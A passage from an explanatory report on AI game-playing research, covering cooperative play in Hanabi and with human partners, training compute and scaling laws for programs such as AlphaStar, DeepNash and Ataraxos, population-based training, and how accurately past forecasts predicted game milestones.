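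The team also proved that, with a large enough reward for randomness, learning always leads to the same joint strategy. The proof covers an idealised process with exact, continuous updates and a separate setting for every situation. An earlier version of the paper also claimed a proof for ordinary training steps, but the researchers found a mistake and now present that result as a conjecture.

The method can fail when the best solution requires a reliable partner. If showing the pet loses 8 points instead of 3, it still nets 2 points when Bob guesses correctly, which is better than ending the game for 1. But while Bob's guesses are partly random, showing the pet isn't worthwhile, so Alice learns to end the game.

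Results in other games are mixed. In Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals in a shared kitchen, cross-play improved even when the setting was ten times the one used for two-player Hanabi. In Yokai, a newer cooperative test game, programs scored the same with familiar and unfamiliar partners only when training was so random that they could no longer learn to play well.

### How unfamiliar are the partners?

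Most cross-play tests combine players from runs of the same program that differ only in their random seeds. Two research groups that wrote the program independently might make different technical choices and produce less compatible players.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, looked for this problem by training 22 variants of other-play in Yokai, eight times each. They kept the 11 variants that played competently. Partners from the same variant averaged 4.89 points and partners from different variants averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports the usual test, though only for one method in one game. The same team created all the variants, so they may differ less than independent programs would.

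Playing with partners trained by entirely different methods is a harder test. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) includes such pairings. Its program, R3D2, played about as well with separately trained copies as with itself, and it played better with off-belief learners than the other programs in the comparison did.

### Playing with people

Fukushima and colleagues studied play with human partners by analysing 2,040 games that Eger and colleagues had collected for a 2017 study. In each game, one of 228 people played with one of three hand-coded programs, chosen at random. The first, Outer, gave informative hints without accounting for how a person would interpret them. Intentional chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. Full did the same and also tried to infer the intentions behind the person's hints.

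| Partner | Human plays that failed | Failure rate when a person played a card right after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | 34.4% | 30.8% |
| Intentional | 17.6% | 8.3% |
| Full | 14.4% | 7.6% |

Outer's hints ruled out more possible cards than those of the other two. But fewer than half the cards it pointed out were playable, and people who took its hints as suggestions to play often lost a life. Average scores ranged from 2.9 with Outer to 12.1 with Intentional.

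The average over the three programs was 7.2, compared with 18.5 for human pairs. This difference exaggerates the effect of playing with a program, because the human pairs came from a website with many experienced players. Two participants also made 53% of the human plays in the study with programs. The difference between Outer and the other programs is more reliable, because it also appeared among people who had played with more than one program.

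Earlier studies, which Fukushima and colleagues summarise, suggest that scores don't fully measure how good a partner is. Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that self-play programs coordinated poorly with people in Overcooked. Other-play programs scored higher with people than ordinary self-play programs did. But Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that people preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one, even though the scores were similar.

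These programs are all much older than Ataraxos or Forkel and colleagues' programs. The cross-play score of 24.46 comes from programs trained by the same method, and all published Ataraxos scores come from teams that share its networks. Neither result measures how well the programs would play with a person.

### Which standard should count?

The case for self-play is that it gives "solved" a definite meaning, because the rules determine the highest possible average score regardless of who is playing. Agreeing on a strategy beforehand is also normal, since experienced human teams write and study long guides to their conventions. If one organisation controls every player, the team's score may be all that matters.

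Bard and colleagues argue that such a strategy is of little use if every teammate must follow it exactly. WTFWThat is an extreme example because its near-perfect score depends on a code that is impractical for people to use. On this view, a program that cooperates well should recognise what an unfamiliar partner intends and adapt.

The second standard has no single right answer. The best way to play with a cautious beginner may work poorly with an expert who uses finesses. The answer becomes definite only after researchers choose a group of partners and specify how often each one appears. There is then a highest possible average score with that group, which a program could in principle reach.

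Bard and colleagues proposed a test with unknown teammates, in which a program watches ten games between its future teammates before joining them. Cross-play between runs of one method is easier because the training method is agreed on beforehand and no player has to adapt. Forkel and colleagues have nearly closed the gap on that easier test for two to four players, but the test with unknown teammates remains largely unsolved.

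It is therefore best to keep "solved" for the self-play problem and to name the partners in any claim about cooperation. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) makes such claims easier to compare by providing artificial partners that imitate how people play on hanab.live. A high score with these partners would be evidence that a system plays well with that site's community, but many other Hanabi players have never learned the community's conventions.

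## How much compute and how many agents does a game take?

The near-perfect Hanabi scores in the previous section took little computation. For each team size, Sokota and colleagues trained the Hanabi version of Ataraxos on a single graphics processor for three days. DeepNash, which never reached the level of the best Stratego players, was trained on 1,024 processors for two to three months.

The table compares the training runs behind the main results. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

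| Program | Training hardware | Duration | Games played | Total compute or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version (2017) | 64 GPUs to update the network, plus self-play machines | 3 days | 4.9 million | – |
| Libratus (2017) | a supercomputer | – | – | millions of core-hours |
| Pluribus (2019) | one 64-core server | 8 days | – | 12,400 core-hours; about $144 |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | a large cluster of GPUs and CPUs | 10 months | – | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP |
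| AlphaStar, final version (2019) | 384 TPUs | 44 days | – | 405,000 TPU-hours |
| DeepNash (2022) | 1,024 TPU nodes | 2–3 months | 5.5 billion | $3.0–4.5 million (estimate) |
| Ataraxos, Stratego (2025) | 16 H100 GPUs, then 4 | 7 days, then 4 days | 163 million | 3,072 GPU-hours; under $8,000 |
| Ataraxos, Hanabi (2025) | one L40 GPU | 3 days per team size | – | 72 GPU-hours per team size |
| Generals.io program (2026) | 4 GPUs | 7 days | – | 672 GPU-hours |

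OpenAI Five plays the team video game Dota 2. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none, with a restricted choice of characters. Its training took 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, according to OpenAI's paper. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP.

Much of that compute was used to train a program whose design kept changing during the ten months. When OpenAI later trained the final design from scratch, it needed only two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and the new version beat the old one in over 98% of games.

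Most of the other figures leave out the compute used to find a good design. For example, Straka and colleagues tested one design choice in the Generals.io program with 20 one-day runs and another with eight two-day runs, each on a single GPU. Together, the two tests took 864 GPU-hours, more than the final training run.

### Why Ataraxos cost so much less than DeepNash

Sokota and colleagues estimate that Ataraxos's 3,072 GPU-hours cost less than $8,000 at 2025 rental prices, or at most $2.60 per GPU-hour. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks often use. At that speed, the whole run would have taken at most 3,072 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of the figure for OpenAI Five.

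The estimate of $3.0–4.5 million for DeepNash also comes from Sokota and colleagues, not from DeepMind. They took the number of processors, 1,024, from DeepMind's paper and applied Google's 2025 rental prices. DeepNash's corresponding author told them, from memory, that training had taken two to three months on third-generation TPUs. Sixty to 90 days of training would be about 1.5 to 2.2 million processor-hours, so the estimate implies a price of about $2 per processor-hour.

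The range covers only the uncertainty about the third month. It doesn't account for errors in the author's memory or the possibility that DeepMind, whose parent company makes the chips, paid much less than the rental price. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, Ataraxos was about 40 times cheaper.

For the self-play training alone, Sokota and colleagues put the saving at about 500 times. Their other figures allow a rough breakdown:

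- *Fewer games.* DeepNash played 5.5 billion games and Ataraxos 163 million, about 34 times fewer.
- *Less training per game.* Ataraxos learned only from moves that turned out much better or worse than its network had expected, at most a quarter of the total. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster.
- *Everything else.* The remaining factor is 500 / (34 × 2.5) ≈ 6. It includes newer chips, a faster simulator and any difference in network size.

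Newer chips could explain most of the last factor. An H100's rated speed is about eight times that of a third-generation TPU, and it costs only about 30% more per hour at the prices above. But programs rarely run at a chip's full speed, so there is no way to tell how much the simulator contributed. The other two factors overlap, because learning from fewer moves also helped Ataraxos learn more from each game.

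The Generals.io results separate software gains from hardware gains more clearly. On the same 64-thread machine, an older simulator ran 8,800 game turns per second and the new one ran 684,000, a 78-fold gain from software. Moving the new simulator to an H200 GPU increased this to 42.8 million turns per second, a further 63-fold gain. Training doesn't speed up by the same amount, because it also requires running the neural network to choose every move and updating it based on the results.

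Straka and colleagues also tested the method of learning only from the most informative moves in Generals.io. After 24 hours, the programs that used it were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of those that didn't. After the same number of game turns, however, the two groups were about equally strong, so the method shortened training time but didn't reduce the amount of play needed.

Compute can also partly replace human knowledge. In the same study, programs with extra rewards for intermediate goals led those that learned only from wins and losses by 150 Elo points after one day of training, but after two days the lead had shrunk to 90.

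### How playing strength grows with compute

A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from a resource such as training compute or network size. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used about 500 GPU-hours to train about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He measured the models against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

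On each board, extra compute made no difference at first. Strength then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until the models matched perfect play. The evidence for this comes from 128 games against MoHex per board, which doesn't show that the models solved the game.

Each step up in board size lowered the rating by 430 points at a given amount of compute, while a tenfold increase in compute raised it by 510. Keeping the same rating on a board one size larger therefore takes 10^(430/510) ≈ 7 times as much compute. When Jones fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone, it predicted the results on larger ones well.

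Perfect play on the 9×9 Hex board took just under three hours of training on one consumer GPU. If the compute needed kept growing sevenfold each time the board grew by one cell per side, the 11×11 board would need 7² = 49 times as much, or about six days on the same GPU. No one can check this estimate against MoHex, because it doesn't play perfectly on a board that large.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board each turn. They expressed it as a formula for the expected score of player *i* against player *j*:

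*E* = *C*ᵢ^*α* / (*C*ᵢ^*α* + *C*ⱼ^*α*)

Here *C* is each player's training compute and *α* measures how much compute matters in the game. The formula assumes that each player has the best network size for its budget and that neither is close to perfect play.

| Game | *α* | Score with twice the compute | Score with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
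| Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |

In Jones's rounded version of the Hex result, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two games in three. He notes that a very simple model gives exactly two in three. In this model, the number of random numbers each player draws is proportional to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute draws two numbers for its opponent's one. Each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so that player wins with probability 2/3. This corresponds to *α* = 1 in the formula.

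The model may match Hex only by coincidence, as Jones acknowledges, and it doesn't fit the other two games. In Connect Four, for example, a program needs about 3.5 times its opponent's compute to score two thirds of the points. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex differs. The cause could be the game itself or the design of the networks.

The formulas also show how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and longer training. In Connect Four, strength grows as network size to the power 0.88 when compute is unlimited, and as compute to the power 0.55 when compute is limited. The best network size therefore grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88 ≈ 0.62. With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times as large, and the rest of the increase should go to longer training. By this standard, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were too small for their compute,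 although a trend from two small games may not apply to Go.

A larger network can make a program worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), programs for checkers and Oware, a close relative of awari, got stronger as their networks grew, up to a point, and then got weaker. The programs hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware programs trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

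Neumann and Gros propose an explanation based on how often each position comes up in training. In Connect Four, early positions come up most often, because every game passes through a small set of them before the possibilities multiply. The network learns these common positions best, and they also matter most for good play. But in checkers and Oware, captures leave few pieces on the board, so many games end in the same few positions. The larger networks evaluated these late positions better and the early ones worse. The two effects appeared together in both games, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

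### Trading training for search

Jones also varied how much the Hex programs searched during play. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to some of his data that predicts the benefit of larger searches from the results of smaller ones.

Whether extra training is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. If training takes *T* units of compute and all the program's future games take *P*, then training ten times as much, which divides the compute for play by 15, changes the total from *T* + *P* to 10*T* + *P*/15. This saves compute only if 14*P*/15 is greater than 9*T*, so *P* must be more than about 9.6 times *T*. A program that serves millions of users could play that much, but one built for a single match would not.

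Ataraxos fits the second case. Its search took about 1.26 seconds of H100 time per move, compared with 0.004 seconds for the network alone. With search, it could play 8.8 million moves before using as much GPU time as its training did.

The benefit of extra search shrank quickly. The lightest search that Sokota and colleagues tested took 0.26 seconds and added 74 Elo points to the network's rating. The search used in the match took nearly five times as long and added 123 points.

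### Four meanings of "how many agents"

Statements about the number of agents behind a result can refer to:

- the *players* in one game
- the *parallel copies* of a program that generate training games at the same time
- the *population*, meaning the different agents that train against one another
- the players who *search* during a game

| Program | Players | Parallel games in training | Population | Players who search |
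|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos, Stratego | 2 | 24,576 | 1 | 1 |
| Ataraxos, five-player Hanabi | 5 | 2,048 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| OpenAI Five | 10, in two teams | thousands | the current version and saved earlier ones | 0 |
| AlphaStar, final version | 2 | thousands | 12, plus saved earlier versions | 0 |

Ataraxos ran 1,536 Stratego games on each of 16 GPUs, with the same network playing both sides in every game. Running more games in parallel would have produced data faster but wouldn't have added a new kind of opponent. Adding agents to a population takes more compute because each new agent needs its own training.

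Extra searchers increase the compute used during play but not during training. In five-player Hanabi, five searchers use about five times as much compute as one, but the first searcher provides more than half of the total gain in score.

### AlphaStar's league and policy-space response oracles

Straka and colleagues describe many game-playing systems as two nested loops. The inner loop trains one agent against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop determines which opponents are in the pool. In plain self-play, the pool contains only the current version of the agent.

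AlphaStar's outer loop was a league with three kinds of agent, which DeepMind described in a 2019 paper:

- *Main agents* were the ones meant to play well. They trained against themselves and against saved versions of every agent in the league, and met the opponents they often lost to more frequently.
- *Main exploiters* trained against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* trained against saved versions of the whole league, to find weaknesses that many of its members shared.

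An exploiter could help train a main agent without being a good all-round player, because the main agent would keep facing any trick that beat it until it learned a defence. StarCraft II has three races, each with its own units, and for each race the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, so the nine exploiters used three quarters of the 405,000 TPU-hours.

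Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, chooses opponents by calculation:

1. Start with a small set of strategies and play them all against each other.
2. Treat the average results as the payoffs of a simple game in which a player's only choice is which strategy to use. Compute a Nash equilibrium of this game.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against that equilibrium mixture.
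4. Add the new agent to the set and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the set contains only "always rock". The best response is "always paper". In the game between these two strategies, the equilibrium is to choose paper every time, so the next agent learns "always scissors". With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to choose each a third of the time. No new agent can beat this mixture, so the method stops.

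PSRO takes a lot of compute in a large game because step 3 requires a full training run each time. The number of pairings also grows quickly, from 45 for ten agents to 4,950 for a hundred.

### The spinning-top argument

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, tried to explain why populations had worked so well. They pictured all of a game's strategies arranged by strength, with the best at the top. The width at each level shows how many strategies beat one another in cycles, as rock, paper and scissors do. They argued that games people enjoy are narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top, because there are many ways to be mediocre but few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everybody.

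The team proved that most real games contain very long cycles. Suppose each strategy uses its early moves to signal a number to the opponent, and the players then use a shared table to decide which of them should lose. If the moves can carry *n* bits of information while either side can still win or lose, there are 2ⁿ of these strategies, and the table can arrange them in any cycle. In Go, players can send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own halves of the board, so the game has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, but they show how large the middle of the spinning top can be.

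Learning a game might require a population of agents. For example, three beginner strategies might beat each other in a cycle, while every intermediate strategy beats all three. An agent that only has to beat the latest version of itself can cycle through the beginner strategies forever. If the next agent has to beat a pool containing all three, it must play at the intermediate level, because no beginner strategy beats the whole pool.

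Czarnecki and colleagues proved a general version for games in which strategies fall into layers and each strategy beats everything in the layers below. Training can't get stuck if the population is at least as large as the widest layer it still has to pass through. If an agent starts with some skill, for example from imitating people, it may start above the widest layer, and training may then need a smaller population.

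Nobody can use this result to choose a population size for a real game. Finding the width of the layers would require searching the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game instead.

The team therefore tested the idea on samples of about 1,000 strategies per game, for small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and 3×3 Go. They generated the strategies using search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. Training began with a population of the weakest strategies and, at each step, replaced the oldest member with a strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among strategies, while populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every experiment.

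A population probably doesn't need to be as large as these experiments suggest. At each step, the team chose the weakest strategy that met the requirement, to avoid biasing their samples towards strong strategies. A real learning method may find a much stronger strategy and skip most of a cycle. The theorem also shows only that a large enough population is sufficient, not that it is necessary.

The Go attacks also pose a problem for the layered model. A novice could beat the adversary that defeated KataGo, so a strategy from a low layer can beat one from near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues allow for such exceptions in a looser version of their theory, which compares whole groups of strategies. But a population of strong players may still leave out a weaker player that can beat them.

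### Can a single learner be enough?

Several programs from 2025 and 2026 reached top-level play without training a population of agents. The Ataraxos programs for Stratego, Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu each came from a single agent that played only against its current version. The Generals.io program was trained the same way.

An earlier Generals.io program, zero v3, used human games, extra rewards and a population of three, and reached the top 25 on the public ladder. The new program used none of these and beat it by 22 games to 1. The new program also had a different network and a much faster simulator, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of using a population. OpenAI Five is only partial evidence for using a single learner, since it sometimes trained against its earlier versions and used detailed rewards designed by people.

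These results can be reconciled with the spinning-top argument. Czarnecki and colleagues count deterministic strategies, which always make the same move in the same position. A single network can choose at random, so it can contain a whole cycle of these strategies. For example, one network that plays rock, paper or scissors with equal probability can replace a population of three agents that each always play one move. The single learners all received some reward for staying random, which helps keep several styles of play in one network.

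However, the results cover a limited range of games. The Generals.io simulator also supports two-against-two games and free-for-alls, but Straka and colleagues trained their program only for two-player games. The games that Ataraxos plays also have at most two sides. None of these programs had to handle shifting alliances or several opponents who each play for themselves.

Whether StarCraft II requires a league is also untested. AlphaStar's league may have been essential because the game is so complex, or it may have made up for a learning method that tended to cycle. Testing this would require training a well-tuned single learner and a league on StarCraft II with the same total compute. The Ataraxos and Generals.io studies didn't make that comparison even in their own games.

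## How accurate were earlier forecasts about games?

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when programs would master particular games, and most of the dates they named have passed. The best forecasts extended a measured trend by about ten years. The worst were either made before there was a trend to measure or were about problems that few people later attempted.

### Chess: forty years instead of ten

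Simon and Newell (1958) made the best-known early forecast in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. In a talk Simon gave in November 1957, they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. It took almost 40 years. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed predictions about AI, the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level.

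In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet a group of AI researchers that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In Creative Computing (1984), Levy put the best programs' ratings at just above 1,600 in 1974 and about 1,850 in 1978. By 1984 one program had reached master level, which starts at 2,200.

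This is a gain of about 60 points a year. Bobby Fischer's rating was 2,780 when he retired, so at that pace a program would reach his level in another 580 / 60 ≈ 10 years, in about 1994. Levy made a similar extrapolation in 1986, using ratings from 1967 to 1985, and also arrived at 1994, according to Phelps and Whitley (1993) in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion among chess players and programmers. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the extrapolation was three years too early over a period of 11 years.

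Expert opinion was less accurate than straight-line extrapolation. In 1984 a panel of specialists could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human at chess, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship estimated when it would happen. The median was about 2000, and the mean was 2005, leaving out those who answered "never". Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later helped design Deep Blue, said 1994. Levy said 2014, 20 years later than his own extrapolation.

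Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Cray Blitz, originally predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 2000. By 1993 he had moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020, because he could not get his program to evaluate correctly whether an isolated passed pawn was a strength or a weakness. The difficulty was real, but Deep Blue beat the world champion four years later.

Another way to extrapolate is from search speed. In the 1993 discussion, Richard Title used the rule that searching one move deeper was worth about 200 rating points. With about 35 legal moves per position, a program that tries the best moves first needs about √35 ≈ 6 times the speed for each extra move of depth. It would need two extra moves, and therefore about 35 times the speed, to get from 2,400 (a good program on a personal computer) to about 2,800 (Kasparov's level). If computers doubled in speed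 every two years, this would take about ten years, until 2003. That fits the results on commercial computers, where programs drew matches with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and Kasparov in 2003. IBM got there sooner by building special chess chips and running many of them at once.

The forecasters also disagreed about what they were forecasting. One participant asked whether "defeat" meant a game or a match, and predicted 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in a match in 1997. Another participant thought there would never be a match, because no champion would agree to play a machine that kept improving.

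Even Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov did not settle which player was stronger. Levy (1997) compared the result with extrapolations from search speed and ratings, and concluded only that Deep Blue was among the top four players in the world, along with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

### Two tables from Maastricht

Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg (1991) took a more systematic approach in *Which games will survive?*, predicting in 1990 how strong programs would be at 16 games in 2000. In 2000, van den Herik's group in Maastricht made a similar table for 2010, and Hsu reproduces both tables. The levels are "solved", above the human champion, equal to the champion, grandmaster (able to beat most human players) and amateur.

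In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) judged that programs around 2000 were better than the best humans at checkers, Othello and Scrabble, and roughly level with the world champion at chess and backgammon.

| Game | Forecast for 2000 | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, Qubic | solved | both solved before 1990 | no real test |
| Nine men's morris | solved | solved in 1993 | right |
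| Go-Moku | solved | solved in 1992 | right |
| Awari | solved | solved in 2002 | two years late |
| Checkers | above champion | above champion by 1996 | right |
| Othello | above champion | above champion by 1994 | right |
| Scrabble | above champion | above champion by 2001 | right |
| Renju | above champion | solved in 2000, without professional opening rules | probably right |
| Backgammon | above champion | level with champion | slightly too high |
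| Chess | equal to champion | Deep Blue's win in 1997 | right |
| Draughts (10×10) | equal to champion | a leading human still won a match in 2012 | too high |
| Bridge | grandmaster or better | the group forecast grandmaster level again for 2010 | too high |
| Go (9×9) | grandmaster | one win against a professional was still news in 2008 | too high |
| Chinese chess | grandmaster | professional level by 2007 | unclear |
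| Go (19×19) | amateur | amateur | right |

Leaving out the two games that were already solved, eight of the 14 forecasts were right or probably right, five were too optimistic and one is unclear. The second table did about as well:

| Game | Forecast for 2010 | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awari | solved | solved in 2002 | right |
| Checkers | solved | solved in 2007 | right |
| Othello | solved | claimed solution in 2023 | 13 years late |
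| Chess | above champion | Deep Fritz beat the champion, Kramnik, in 2006 | right |
| Scrabble | above champion | already true by 2001 | right |
| Draughts (10×10) | above champion | a leading human still won a match in 2012 | too high |
| Backgammon | champion level or better | level with champion by 2001 | right |
| Go (9×9) | equal to champion | one win in three games against a professional in 2008 | probably too high |
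| Chinese chess | equal to champion | professional 7-dan in 2007 | close |
| Shogi | grandmaster | win against a female professional in 2010 | right |
| Bridge | grandmaster | little evidence from matches | unclear |
| Go (19×19) | amateur | about amateur 1-dan | right |

The second table also included Hex, Amazons and Lines of Action, but too few programs played leading humans at these games to allow a fair grade.

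The forecast for Othello was the largest error, but Van den Herik and colleagues correctly predicted how many positions computers would be able to list exhaustively. According to Scheuring's *Solved Games (I)* (2010), they expected the limit to rise from 10¹¹ to 10¹³. The database behind the checkers proof held 3.9 × 10¹³ positions. Scheuring writes that progress far exceeded the forecast because checkers has around 10²¹ positions. However, the proof never listed all of these.

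The same trend gave little reason to expect a solution to Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions. Unlike checkers, Othello fills the board as play goes on, so there is no comparably small set of endings to work back from. Allis had already doubted in 1994 that a solution was near. The table's forecast may have relied too much on how well programs already played, which is weak evidence of how close a game is to a proof.

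### Go before AlphaGo

The forecast in both tables was only amateur play on the full Go board, and most specialists remained cautious. In a 2004 editorial for the ICGA Journal, which covers computer games, van den Herik expected slow progress in chess, Chinese chess and shogi until at least 2010, "and for Go even longer". He expected this despite considerable earlier work on Go. A special issue he edited in 2002 reported more than a dozen doctoral theses on computer Go and more than 50 programs over three decades.

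In a 2007 magazine article, Feng-hsiung Hsu extrapolated from Deep Blue and predicted that a machine could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years. His timing was right, as AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later. But Hsu expected the machine to win by brute-force search, as Deep Blue had, whereas AlphaGo relied on neural networks to choose a small number of moves to search.

The Go results from 2008 to 2012 would also have supported an early date. In 2008 a program given an eight-stone head start beat an 8-dan professional, and in 2012 the program Zen, given four stones, beat a 9-dan professional. That is an improvement of one stone a year, and a straight line through the two results reaches an even game in 2016.

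Two games against different professionals are weak evidence of a trend. Crazy Stone, another leading program, still needed a four-stone handicap to beat a professional in 2013. A forecast based on that year's results would have given a later date, as most experts' forecasts did.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

One possible explanation for the surprise is that DeepMind simply used far more hardware than earlier Go programmers. The ratings in DeepMind's 2016 paper allow a rough check:

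| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 processor cores | about 1,930 |
| AlphaGo | one machine with 8 GPUs | about 2,890 |
| AlphaGo | a cluster with 176 GPUs | about 3,140 |

Moving AlphaGo from one machine to the cluster added 250 points, about a fifth of its total lead of 1,210 points over Crazy Stone. AlphaGo already led by 960 points on a single machine, so extra hardware during play explains only a small part of the jump.

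However, AlphaGo also needed about four weeks of training on 50 GPUs and was designed by a large professional team, whereas most earlier Go programs came from individuals or small academic groups. The neural networks were the main advance, but DeepMind could use them only because it had the computing power and staff to train them.

AlphaGo broke the trend in Go programs, but it was less surprising as a result in deep learning, where similar networks had already produced rapid gains in image recognition. Forecasters who looked only at the record of Go programs missed this because the most important advance had come from outside computer Go.

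### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

In mid-2016, a few months after AlphaGo's win, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when various tasks would be "feasible" for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. Each researcher saw only a random selection of tasks, so the medians are based on few answers. One question about Atari games had 19 answers in one wording and 20 in another, according to *Atari early* (Grace, 2020).

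In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the forecasts for 32 tasks, eight of which concern games. The table shows how many years the researchers thought it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and Levermore's verdicts.

| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | Probability he scored | Achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 90% | yes |
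| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 50% | no |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft II | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50% | no |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50% | no |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 10% | no |
| Outperform professional testers at all Atari games | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | no |
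| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after less than ten minutes | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | no |
| Explain a program's choice of moves in a game | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | yes |

Levermore allowed 5.5 years for a task to become feasible, plus one year for a laboratory to do it. He then rounded the researchers' forecast down to the nearest probability they had given. For example, he scored Angry Birds at 50%, because the 5.5-year mark falls between the years when their forecast reached 50% and 90%.

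He used the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

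Levermore concluded that AI had progressed more slowly than expected at playing games, and faster at writing text and code. The seven tasks that involve playing a game support this. Their probabilities add up to 2.7, so the researchers expected between two and three successes, but only the poker forecast came true. Their Brier score on these seven tasks was still good:

(0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 7 ≈ 0.11

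Earlier forecasters were somewhat too optimistic about games, but they lost few points for the tasks AI systems did not achieve, because they had given most of them a chance of 50% or less.

### Disputed verdicts

Levermore changed two verdicts after readers objected. He first counted StarCraft II as achieved, but changed this to not achieved after deciding that "the best human players" had to mean the very best. AlphaStar had beaten one of them, Serral, in about two thirds of their games, but only when Serral played under heavy restrictions. The change did not affect the score, because a forecast of 50% adds 0.25 whether or not the milestone is achieved.

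Levermore's other change was to switch the task of explaining a program's moves from no to yes. Because the forecast was 10%, this raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.81. Spread over 32 tasks, the extra 0.8 adds 0.025 to the average, which explains the whole increase in the researchers' score from 0.19 to 0.21. The evidence for the change was weak. Levermore had played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well, and had asked it to describe an imaginary game by an Atari program. Neither test shows that ChatGPT could correctly explain why another program made its actual moves.

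Levermore's verdict on the Atari task is also doubtful. In 2020 DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard test set. Grace judged that the task was more likely than not already feasible, six years before the median forecast. Atari made hundreds of games, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a list of 123, so Agent57's success suggests that a similar program could learn the rest. If Levermore had counted the task as achieved, the overall score would have risen to about 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

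In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander also marks the Atari task as not achieved, but he describes it as beating "the best human Atari players". The original question was about professional game testers, who had about two hours to practise each game. Grace found higher scores online for some of the games, so the two versions of the question may well have different answers.

### StarCraft: one program, two answers

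On the forecasting website Metaculus, 258 people answered a question about StarCraft II, *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*. Their median forecast was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020. The question resolved on 24 January 2019, when DeepMind announced AlphaStar's 5–0 win against MaNa. That was about six and a half months before the median and five days before the start of the middle half.

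The survey question was much stricter, requiring a program to beat the best human players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. Metaculus resolved its question as yes based on AlphaStar's matches, but Levermore judged that they didn't meet the survey's standard. The Metaculus forecasters therefore look slightly too pessimistic about StarCraft, while the surveyed researchers look too optimistic.

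### Later rounds of the survey

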